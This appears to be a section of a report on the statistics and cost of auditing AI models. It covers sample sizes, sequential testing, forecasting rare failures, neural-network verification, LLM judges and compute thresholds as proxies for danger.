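Because of the cube root, an auditor needs about Lε/δ³ tests for a tolerance of δ, so halving the tolerance multiplies the number of tests by eight. If L is 1 and the model is wrong 5% of the time, a tolerance of 2 points takes 6,250 tests and a tolerance of 1 point takes 50,000. Measuring the same model's accuracy to within 1 point takes about 1,825 tests. This comparison is rough because Wang's formula leaves out a constant multiplier whose value is unknown.

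Wang's summary that "better models are harder to audit" is true only if the tolerance shrinks along with the error rate. At a fixed tolerance of 1 point, the number of tests in Wang's figures falls from 50,000 for a model with a 5% error rate to 10,000 for one with a 1% error rate. If the tolerance has to equal the error rate, the number rises from 400 to 10,000. As models improve, it therefore becomes easier for a relying party to check whether calibration is good enough for a fixed purpose, but harder to rank the best models.

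The bound also describes the worst case, in which the gap may rise and fall as confidence changes. Wang notes that if the auditor knows the gap follows a formula with a few unknown numbers, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tests, as it does for accuracy.

For 11 well-known benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, Wang calculates a floor, the smallest difference in calibration that the benchmark can detect, and compares it with the improvements that developers typically claim. In 7 of the 11, the middle of the typical range is below the floor. But the floor is for calibration, and those improvements appear to be gains in ordinary scores. The last column below gives the margin for accuracy, calculated with the formula that Wang uses elsewhere in the preprint.

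| Benchmark | Questions | Typical claimed gain (points) | Wang's calibration floor (points) | Accuracy margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 2 to 5 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 2 to 5 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5 to 15 | 11.2 | 4.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 5 to 15 | 13.6 | 7.1 |

With the accuracy margin, the middle of the typical range falls short in only one of 11 cases, the scores for single subjects within MMLU. The smaller gains on GPQA Diamond are still doubtful, but the preprint doesn't establish that most published improvements are noise.

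Wang reports that 65% of MMLU's subjects can't be used to rank the three models tested, but this again compares gaps in accuracy with calibration floors, and some of those floors are larger than the formula gives. For professional law, Wang lists a floor of 17.5 points, but the formula gives about 6 if L is 1 and about 10 if L is 5, the highest value Wang allows. Wang also reports a 100% error rate for one model on 701 WinoGrande questions, each of which has two options, so guessing would get about half right. A marking error seems more likely than a model that is always wrong.

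Wang makes a more consequential mistake in the figures for small groups, by drawing a new random sample for every group when one sample could cover them all. In an illustration based on the EU's AI Act, the preprint calculates that checking calibration for ten groups, the smallest making up 5% of patients, would take 1.25 million labelled medical images, more than the roughly 700,000 in the collections that Wang counts. By Wang's own formula, the check is feasible, because a single random sample of 125,000 would include enough patients from the smallest group and at least as many from each of the others.

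An auditor may need fewer tests if they can choose the confidence levels at which to test the model and adjust the choice as results come in. Wang claims that the error then falls to about √(ε/m), however abruptly the gap changes. Measuring to within 1 point at a 5% error rate would take about 500 tests instead of 50,000, again ignoring the constant multiplier. In an experiment on MMLU with three models, 2,000 chosen tests measured calibration error to within about 0.8 to 0.9 points for each model, although L ranged from 1.4 to 2.45.

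The proof of that result appears to rely on an unjustified assumption that the gap can stay close to zero only over a narrow range of confidence levels. L limits how fast the gap can change, but nothing prevents the gap from staying small over the whole range. The auditor would then struggle to tell whether it was positive or negative, so the large saving is not proven for the worst case. The experiment is still encouraging, though it covers only one benchmark. An auditor would also need to see the model's confidence for each question, which black-box access may not provide.

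### What the tests cost

Every count so far assumes that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Wang shows that without correct answers an auditor can't establish calibration in the worst case, however much computing power is available. A judge model (an AI system that grades other systems' answers) that knows chemistry can supply many of the correct answers itself, so the preprint goes too far in extending this result to judges of any ability. But somebody still has to check that the judge is right, and for difficult questions that means paying an expert.

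The price of a test can vary more than a millionfold. The first three rows below use round prices chosen for illustration. The price in the last row comes from the essay about running out of benchmarks, which gives an estimate of over $1 million for 50 tasks, or at least $20,000 each.

| Kind of test | Price per test | 385 tests (a rate to within 5 points) | 2,995 tests (failures below 0.1%) | 9,604 tests (a rate to within 1 point) |
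|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question marked by a program | $0.01 | $4 | $30 | $96 |
| Task for an AI agent, marked by a program | $2 | $770 | $6,000 | $19,200 |
| Answer that an expert reads for three minutes at $100 an hour | $5 | $1,900 | $15,000 | $48,000 |
| New 32-hour task with two human timings | $20,000 | $7.7 million | $60 million | $192 million |

Cost hardly limits the number of tests when a program can grade the answers, so an auditor may as well use the longer tests that reduce false alarms. These tests are fairer to the developer, but they become expensive when experts have to read the answers. For a 0.1% limit, the zero-failure test costs about $15,000 at the table's price, and the test that allows 12 failures costs about $97,000. The longer test also takes one reader 970 hours, or about six months of full-time work, so an auditor with a deadline would need several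 readers who grade alike.

No auditor is likely to pay for as many tests as the last row lists when the tasks are the longest ones. If a model succeeded at five out of five randomly chosen tasks (the number METR used for Claude Opus 5.5), its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Claims about a model's ability to do several days of work therefore have to rest largely on other evidence, such as trends across models and the judgement of people who have read the transcripts.

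Most of the $20,000 pays for people's time, and an auditor has to spend that part only once per task. The auditor can reuse the tasks on the next model, paying only for computing and marking, as long as they stay secret and are hard enough to tell models apart. The auditor has to replace, at full price, any task that leaks into training data or that every new model completes easily.

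## Can better-chosen tests or mathematical proof lower the cost?

An auditor who tests a fixed number of randomly chosen requests ignores useful information they may have, such as which kinds of request the model handles badly or how earlier models did on the same questions. Several statistical methods use this information to reduce the number of tests needed, but each adds an assumption that could be wrong. Only a mathematical proof can show that a system behaves properly on every possible input.

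### Testing group by group

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the inputs into groups, tests each group separately and weights each result by the group's share of real traffic. This helps with testing a rare language, and it can also make the overall failure rate cheaper to measure.

Suppose 95% of requests are easy and the model fails on 1% of them, while the other 5% are hard and it fails on half of them. The overall failure rate is 3.45%. Measuring that to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 5,120 requests chosen at random. If the auditor fixes the mix at 95 to 5, about 3,370 are enough, because the share of hard requests in the sample no longer varies by chance. Including more hard requests than their 5% share lowers the total to about 2,200, of which about 460 are hard.

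The best split puts more tests where the outcome is least predictable. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) proves that an auditor who knew the chance p of success on each question would get the most precise estimate by picking questions with probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)). In the example, each hard request would be five times as likely to be picked as an easy one. The auditor can roughly estimate p from a small pilot, and poor estimates waste tests without biasing the result.

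Mistakes about the groups' shares do more damage. If hard requests make up 10% of traffic but the auditor assumes 5%, the auditor will report a failure rate of about 3.45% instead of the true 5.9%, however many requests they test. Auditors often have to take the shares from the developer's own logs, and the developer has a reason to describe its traffic as easy.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

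Ordinary statistics don't allow an auditor to watch the results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that a standard confidence interval is reliable only if the number of tests is set in advance. An auditor who recalculates it after every test and keeps testing will eventually, by chance, get an interval that excludes the true rate.

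Sequential testing replaces the standard interval with a stricter calculation that stays valid however often the auditor checks the results. One version works like a series of bets. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate below 0.1%. The auditor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.9995/0.999 (about 1.0005) each time the system handles a request correctly, and halves it after each failure. If the score reaches 20, the auditor accepts the claim.

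To see why this is safe, take a system that fails at exactly 0.1%. On average, each request multiplies its score by:

0.999 × (0.9995/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.5 = 1

The score therefore doesn't grow on average. Because it also starts at 1 and never goes below zero, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The general rule in *CELEUS* (2026) is to stop when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the chance of error the auditor will accept (here 5%).

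A system that never fails passes this test after 5,987 requests, and each failure adds about 1,385 more. If the true failure rate is a tenth of the limit, the test takes about 6,950 requests on average, compared with 19,400 for the fixed test that allows 12 failures. If an expert is paid $5 to read each answer, the test costs about $35,000 instead of $97,000. If the true rate is half the limit, the test takes about 19,500 requests on average, so the auditor saves nothing. However, that system will eventually pass if the auditor keeps testing, whereas it fails the fixed test 18% of the time.

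Letting the auditor keep looking doubles the number of requests a faultless system needs to pass, compared with 2,995 in the fixed zero-failure test. If the auditor bets more boldly, a faultless system passes in 3,327, but each failure then divides the score by ten, and a system at half the permitted rate has only about an even chance of ever passing. The auditor also needs a budget at which to stop, because a bad system's score may drift towards zero forever.

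Sequential tests still depend on how the auditor picks the cases. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies a Bayesian version to language models. The auditor starts with a range of plausible scores, updates it after each answer and stops when it is narrow enough. The choice of when to stop doesn't affect the validity of a Bayesian conclusion, but the starting assumptions do. According to the paper, the decision to stop may be undermined if the auditor chooses questions based on earlier answers or if the model changes during the test.

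Other methods do let the auditor change the plan during the audit. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes one for an auditor who has not decided beforehand which groups to examine or how to sample them. An auditor who notices halfway through that a medical model is bad at dosage questions could then investigate further without invalidating the statistics. Hsu and Shekhar used earlier models' results to pick informative questions, but on some of their synthetic datasets picking at random worked better. If a selection rule almost never picks certain questions, a single answer to one of them counts so heavily that the auditor has to bet cautiously throughout.

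### Estimating a benchmark score from a few questions

Questions on a benchmark overlap, since a model that solves one equation will probably solve the next. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used this overlap to shrink several benchmarks, and reported that 100 curated questions were enough to accurately estimate a model's score on the 14,000 questions of MMLU. If the 100 questions were chosen at random, the margin of error for a score near 80% would be about 8 percentage points.

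The method uses earlier models' results to group questions with similar patterns of right and wrong answers, and picks representatives from each group. It then predicts the new model's answers to the remaining questions using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for estimating a model's full benchmark score from a small number of questions. It used 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Each method was given a new model's answers to only 50 questions. When the new models resembled the old ones, the tinyBenchmarks method reduced the average error by 30% compared with a plain random sample. Picking 50 questions at random and fitting a regression (a formula, based on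 earlier models, that predicts the full score from those 50 results) reduced it by 37%. Getting the same reduction from a plain random sample would take roughly two and a half times as many questions. Selecting the questions carefully made very little difference.

Zhang and colleagues then used weaker models to predict the scores of the strongest ones. None of the earlier methods consistently beat simply averaging the scores on random questions. This is a serious weakness for an auditor, because new frontier models are the ones whose scores nobody knows yet.

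One method kept an advantage, though usually a modest one. It predicts the new model's result on every question, then uses the model's results on the questions it was asked to correct the prediction. Suppose the auditor asks 50 questions and the model scores 84% on them, while the predictions for those questions averaged 78%. The predictions were 6 points too low, so if they average 80% over the remaining questions, the corrected estimate is about 86%. Bad predictions make this estimate less precise, but they don't systematically push it up or down. The saving depends on the correlation between predicted and actual results. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of questions needed, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only about 9%.

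Wu and colleagues combine this correction with adaptive choice of questions. In their experiments, this matched the precision of random sampling with as few as a fifth of the questions. Their guarantee doesn't require the predictions to be right, but it is approximate and becomes more accurate as the number of questions grows. When they tried a standard formula that gives an exact guarantee, the margin of error from 1,200 answers was 1.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too wide to be useful.

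It is still hard to predict how new kinds of model will perform on tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calibrates several prediction methods on one generation of models and tests them on the next. All but one of the methods became less accurate as the new models' abilities moved further beyond those of the old models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on others, using only earlier models as reference data, and tests this on 27 releases. A few real scores from the new model improved the predictions more than data on additional old models did. There seems to be no good substitute for running some tests on the new model itself.

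*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) notes that most methods for selecting tests need a table of past results, which is expensive to collect and often patchy. When multiple-choice questions cost a cent each, an auditor may as well run the whole benchmark. Selecting tests is more worthwhile when each test is expensive, or when an organisation has hundreds of models to check. Wu and colleagues mention that a single run of HELM can cost $9,337 in fees to model providers.

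A small published subset also makes cheating easier, because a developer can raise its model's estimated score on all 14,000 questions by training on just 100 of them.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

When failures are rare, most tests find none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a request it usually refuses may still have, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. The paper calls this chance the request's elicitation probability.

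The method measures the elicitation probability of each of 100 to 1,000 requests and uses the ten highest. It converts each probability p to −log(−log p) and assumes that, on this scale, the highest probability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect among many more requests.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on the straight-line assumption it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests. That gives about 0.2% for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who had seen nothing above 1 in 10,000 could then expect 100,000 requests to include one that works about once in 60 tries.

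Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on Anthropic's models. They generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used small samples to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

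The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the others must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors involved tiny probabilities, where a factor of 3,000 may not change any decision. But an auditor couldn't use such a forecast to verify a claim of one failure in a million.

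The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a sample follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes the one called the Gumbel distribution. Ten points are few to fit a line to, and the sample may not include values extreme enough for the pattern to appear. More worryingly, if a type of jailbreak is so rare that the sample contains no example of it, the line will not account for it. Jones and colleagues also assume that users will send the same mix of requests as the auditor tested, but acknowledge that real adversaries adapt.

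The saving also depends on the auditor's access to the model. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's internal scores, which requires grey-box access. An auditor with black-box access has to estimate each probability by asking the same question many times. Asking 1,000 questions 100 times each produces as many answers as asking 100,000 different questions once. In a smaller experiment that estimated probabilities by repeated asking, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

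### What a proof adds

Testing a sample of inputs can't establish a claim that covers every input, such as "no prompt will make our model reveal the password", and an auditor can't test them all. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that in the worst case, a black-box checker would have to send every one of them. Checking all inputs is practical only if a compact rule describes them and the checker can reason about that rule instead of the individual prompts.

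The user gives a neural-network verifier a network, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and the program tries to prove that none of those inputs leads to an unsafe output. A typical input set contains every image that differs from a given photograph of a stop sign by at most a small amount at each pixel. The unsafe outputs are then all the answers other than "stop sign".

Most verifiers track ranges of values. If a neuron calculates 2a − b, and a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the result must lie between −1 and 2. The verifier passes such ranges from layer to layer through to the output. If the output range contains no unsafe values, the property holds for every input in the set, including those nobody would have thought to test.

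The ranges tend to be too wide. If a later neuron subtracts two quantities that always rise and fall together, a program that stores only a separate range for each has to include the case where one is at its highest and the other at its lowest. When the final range overlaps the unsafe outputs, the network may be able to produce an unsafe output, or the ranges may just be too wide. The program then splits the problem into smaller pieces and recomputes the ranges, while also searching for an actual input that breaks the rule.

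In the worst case, a proof about a neural network has to cover far too many cases. A common type of neuron passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it is either on or off. A network of 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰. A good program can rule out most of them without checking each one, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that avoids this exponential growth in every case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, which means they should never certify a false property but may fail to certify a true one.

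### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the main track had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of under two and a half minutes each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A simple program meant to show what non-experts could achieve settled 46%.

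The networks ranged from 100 parameters (roughly, weights) to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, accounted for only 18 of the problems. The benchmark devoted to vision transformers used networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, whereas language models, which are also transformers, can have hundreds of billions.

The properties were also narrow. Most covered only inputs close to a single example. In one set of problems, the property was that a robot would still recognise an object if its camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A few covered every state a control system could be in, but the networks involved had at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

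Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. One classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66.0% of the images that its answer was correct and would stay the same under small changes. Across the six networks, about 5% of 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

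Even a claimed proof needs checking, because verifiers have bugs. The organisers marked 94 results from the fourth-placed program, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but confirming that none exists is harder. The organisers hope eventually to require a written proof that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, while computers round them, so a borderline result may change with the software or machine.

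Writing these programs is getting cheaper. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, and its creators built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Knowing how a network works can make a proof about it shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how networks calculate their answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used this approach to try to prove a minimum accuracy for very small transformers that pick the largest number in a list.

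The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but for lists of ten numbers from 0 to 63 it would take about 10¹⁸ runs. A researcher who understands which part of the network compares the numbers and which part copies the one it selects to the output can reason about each part separately and skip most of the runs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method as a program that takes the network's weights and the researcher's explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the minimum is still valid but too low to be useful.

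Shorter proofs gave looser bounds. No explanation captures everything a network does, and the proof has to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. If the omitted parts have no pattern, the proof must cover the case where they all push towards a wrong answer at once, and these allowances add up from one part of the network to the next. The 2024 study called them "compounding structureless errors" and considered them a key obstacle, even though its networks had only one layer. It suggested replacing the worst-case assumption with a typical one, which might produce much better numbers, but the result would be an estimate rather than a proof.

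*Evaluating Explanations* lists Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025) as later studies that used the method. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related approach to the full GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It tries to certify that the model's next token stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input text. For changes of up to 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

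That figure depends on a safety factor. The calculation produced some false certificates, so the researchers widened its error allowance until none remained among the 450 cases they tested by random sampling and deliberate attack. With a smaller allowance, the rate had been 54%. A certificate that relies on a factor tuned this way is partly a statistical result and might fail on a case outside the 450.

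### Can anyone prove that a model is harmless?

Proof is most useful when someone is looking for the failure. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so a failure rate of one in a billion gives little protection if the attacker can find the input that fails. A proof covers every input, including that one. It also removes the need to keep the test secret, because a developer who trains a model to satisfy a proven property has made the property true. Proofs of useful properties already exist for networks that steer aircraft away from collisions, which have five inputs and 300 neurons. Some of those properties first took days to check, and the 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each.

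Mathematical proof requires someone to define the property mathematically, and nobody knows how to do that for "harmless". Whether an answer about household chemicals is harmful depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next. Faster computers wouldn't solve this problem, because verification requires a precise set of unsafe outputs, and any list of forbidden sentences would miss their paraphrases.

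One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, shows how much a substitute can differ from the original claim. It covers two small classifiers for chatbots, one that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and one that detects medical questions. Each sentence that a classifier should detect was reworded into variations with the same meaning, and a language model turned every variation into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those points.

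The proof is exact, but the box is only a guess at what the sentence means. It includes points that match no sentence, and may leave out phrasings that the generator didn't produce. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turned the sentences into numbers, which is much larger than the 4,000-parameter classifier. The paper suggests using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. An auditor could then rely on the proof for the filter's behaviour inside the boxes, but would still have to test real sentences to find out how many fall outside.

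## When can a cheaper measure stand in for the property that matters?

The boxes in safeNLP are a proxy, a cheaper measure that stands in for the property people care about. Auditors constantly rely on proxies, such as an AI model's marking of answers, because experts are expensive. Lawmakers use one too when they count the computing power that went into a model, because nobody can easily measure how dangerous the model is. But a proxy introduces a kind of error that testing more cases doesn't reduce.

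### An error that more tests can't remove

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a medical chatbot answers correctly, and marks the answers with a program that looks for key phrases. The proxy gap is the difference between the share of answers the program passes and the share that are really correct. If the gap is g, the auditor tests n random answers, and σ² is the variance of a single result, then:

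expected squared error = g² + σ²/n

For pass-or-fail results, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers the program passes. Running more tests shrinks the sampling error, σ²/n, but does not change g².

If 80% of the answers are correct and the program passes 83%, the gap g is 3 percentage points. With 10,000 tests, the sampling variance σ²/n is about 0.000014, and the squared gap g² is 0.0009, or 64 times as large. The typical error is the square root of their sum, 3.02 points. Doctors would have the same typical error if they marked 175 random answers. A million tests would only reduce the program's error to 3.00 points, and no number of tests would make its estimate more accurate than one from 178 random answers marked by doctors.

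A large test of a proxy can mislead people more than a small one. Suppose the true rate is 80% but the proxy's rate is 83%. After 10,000 tests, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 82.3% to 83.7%, so it looks precise but excludes the true rate. After 100 tests, the interval is about 15 points wide and usually includes the true rate.

Whether a gap of 3 points matters depends on the claim. The program gives the right verdict if the developer claims that at least 70% of answers are correct, but it will pass a false claim of at least 82%, and running more tests makes that error more likely. The auditor rarely knows the size of the gap in advance, so they have to measure the real property on at least some cases.

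### Can an AI model mark the answers?

An expert reader costs $5 per answer, so auditors have an obvious reason to use a judge model instead. But judges have well-known biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites studies showing that judges tend to favour their own outputs and longer answers, and that the order of the options can affect their choice. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible several judges were to 12 kinds of bias. The overall rate was 35% for the old GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10% to 12% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. The worst bias for o4-mini was length, at 30.5%, though newer judges may do better.

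An LLM judge's verdicts can be inconsistent as well as biased. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined the probabilities behind one judge's verdicts on pairs of answers. For 43% of the pairs, the probability was between 20% and 80%, so asking again would often have reversed the verdict. Asking many times would average out this randomness but not the bias.

A judge that is worse than the models it marks can rank them backwards. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. A therefore agrees with the judge on 95 questions and B on 85, so A appears to be 10 points better when it is 10 points worse. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens with yes-or-no questions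 if the models get right every question that the judge does. In a more realistic test, they had Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on MMLU, mark the top ten models on that benchmark. The resulting order was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

Developers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with human experts. This is weak evidence, because a judge that agrees 95% of the time could still overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5. In the worst case, an auditor could trust the judge's ranking of two models only if their scores differed by more than 10 points.

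### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference lets an auditor use a biased judge and correct for its bias. Experts mark a small random sample of the answers the judge has marked, and the auditor adjusts the judge's overall pass rate by the difference between the experts' pass rate and the judge's on that sample. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar correction for predicting benchmark scores, with predictions in place of the judge's marks.

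Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable. The judge passes 90% of the acceptable answers and catches 80% of the unacceptable ones, so it agrees with the experts 89% of the time. It passes 83% of 10,000 answers. On another 500 answers, the judge passes 84% and the experts pass 90.4%, a difference of 6.4 points. Adding this difference to 83% gives a corrected estimate of 89.4%.

The correction removes the bias, but the result is less precise than the experts' marks alone, because the judge's many mistakes make the 6.4 points uncertain. Dorner and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to average the corrected estimate with the experts' result. In this example, the best weights are about 43% for the corrected estimate and 57% for the experts' result.

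| Method | Estimate | 95% margin from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 83.0% | 0.7 points |
| Experts alone, 500 answers | 90.4% | 2.6 points |
| Judge, fully corrected | 89.4% | 2.9 points |
| Weighted average | 90.0% | 2.2 points |

Without the judge, the experts would have to mark about 712 answers to reach a margin of 2.2 points. The judge therefore saves about 212 expert readings, or about $1,060 at $5 each. If each of its 10,500 judgements costs one cent, the judge costs $105 and the auditor saves about $955 overall. At ten cents each, the judgements cost $1,050, which cancels almost all of the saving.

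### Why the saving is limited

A better judge would further reduce the number of expert labels needed, but Dorner and colleagues proved a limit. If the judge marks answers correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the audited model gives a good answer, the judge can at most halve that number. This holds however many answers the judge marks and however the auditor combines its marks with the experts' labels, provided the estimate is unbiased.

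The saving is limited because, under that condition, a failing mark from the judge is weak evidence that an answer is bad. A judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the model wrongly fails at least as many good answers as it correctly fails bad ones. In the example above, the judge fails 17% of the answers (9% are good answers and 8% are bad ones). Because so many of its failing marks are wrong, its marks correlate only loosely with the experts'. The largest possible saving equals the square of that correlation. This saving is about 31% here and can't exceed 50% when the condition holds.

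In experiments, the savings were often much smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving in labels on MMLU with several judges, and on MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. Judges that gave right-or-wrong marks saved more than half the labels only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using probabilities increased the savings, but they were still under half for models near the frontier.

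The proof assumes that the auditor chooses at random which answers the experts label and has no other information about the judge. It also doesn't apply when marking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when a program can confirm that a proposed password opens a file. Dorner and colleagues extended the result to judges that make fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels to a quarter of what it would be without the judge, and one that makes a tenth as many could reduce it to a twentieth.

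These conditions are hard to meet when failures are rare. If a chatbot gives harmful help on only 0.1% of requests, a judge has to agree with the experts more than 99.9% of the time to avoid the limit. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It agrees with the experts about 99% of the time, yet using it would reduce the number of expert labels needed on randomly chosen answers by only about 9%.

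The auditor can do better by having experts read the answers the judge flags, but must then find out how many harmful answers the judge misses. One way is to plant answers known to be harmful. If the judge catches all of 299 such answers, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. The judge could then screen about 3,025 of the chatbot's answers, and the experts would read the 30 or so that it flags. If none is harmful, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. This takes about 330 expert readings instead of 2,995, although the chance of error in each step lowers the overall confidence to about 90%. It also relies on the planted answers being like the harmful answers the chatbot would really give. If the planted ones are more blatant, the judge may miss more than 1% of the real ones.

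Several papers try to improve on the basic correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the correction is unbiased for any number of labels and gives a formula for its variance, which an auditor could use to plan how many labels to buy. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates from labelled answers, then allows for those rates when testing a claim on a large unlabelled set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and lets them differ between types of answer.

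None of this seems to overturn the limit. Knowing a judge's error rates from earlier work can save more labels, because the proof assumes the auditor doesn't know them. But a judge's bias can vary widely from one model to another, so error rates measured on last year's model may not hold for this year's. An auditor who doesn't want to assume they hold has to collect new labels for each model.

A better judge is rarely the main expense. In one comparison in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, a frontier model found all the top-ranked items for about 42 cents, and a cheaper judge, once corrected, found most of them for less. The experts cost far more than either judge.

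### Training compute as a proxy for danger

Some laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for dangerous capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

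Training compute is a useful stand-in because developers can estimate it before they finish training, or even before they start. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Testing the same model for dangerous abilities could take weeks of expert work, and nobody could begin until the model existed. An outsider still needs evidence about the developer's hardware to verify the compute total.

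Even an exact total is weak evidence about any particular danger. If the developer of that model had used 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the total would have risen to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's threshold, but the model would probably have been almost equally capable. The type of training data matters too. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models but at 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller model of that kind might be dangerous.

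The gap also changes as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below the threshold. Developers can also gain ability with relatively little extra training by training a small model on a large one's outputs or by letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

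Compute therefore works better for deciding which models to test than for deciding which are safe. Some developers will have to test harmless models if the threshold is too low, and a dangerous model may go untested if it is too high. The EU's law allows for both errors, since the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risks, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing them. But those decisions require evidence about the model itself, so they cost more than counting operations.

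### Benchmark scores as a proxy for real work

A benchmark score may be higher or lower than real-world performance justifies. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that overlap between training data and test questions inflates scores by rewarding memory instead of reasoning, and that relying on a single AI judge favours answers in the style that judge prefers. Faulty tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified lower scores. Because these errors work in opposite directions and differ between models, an auditor can't correct for them by subtracting a standard amount.

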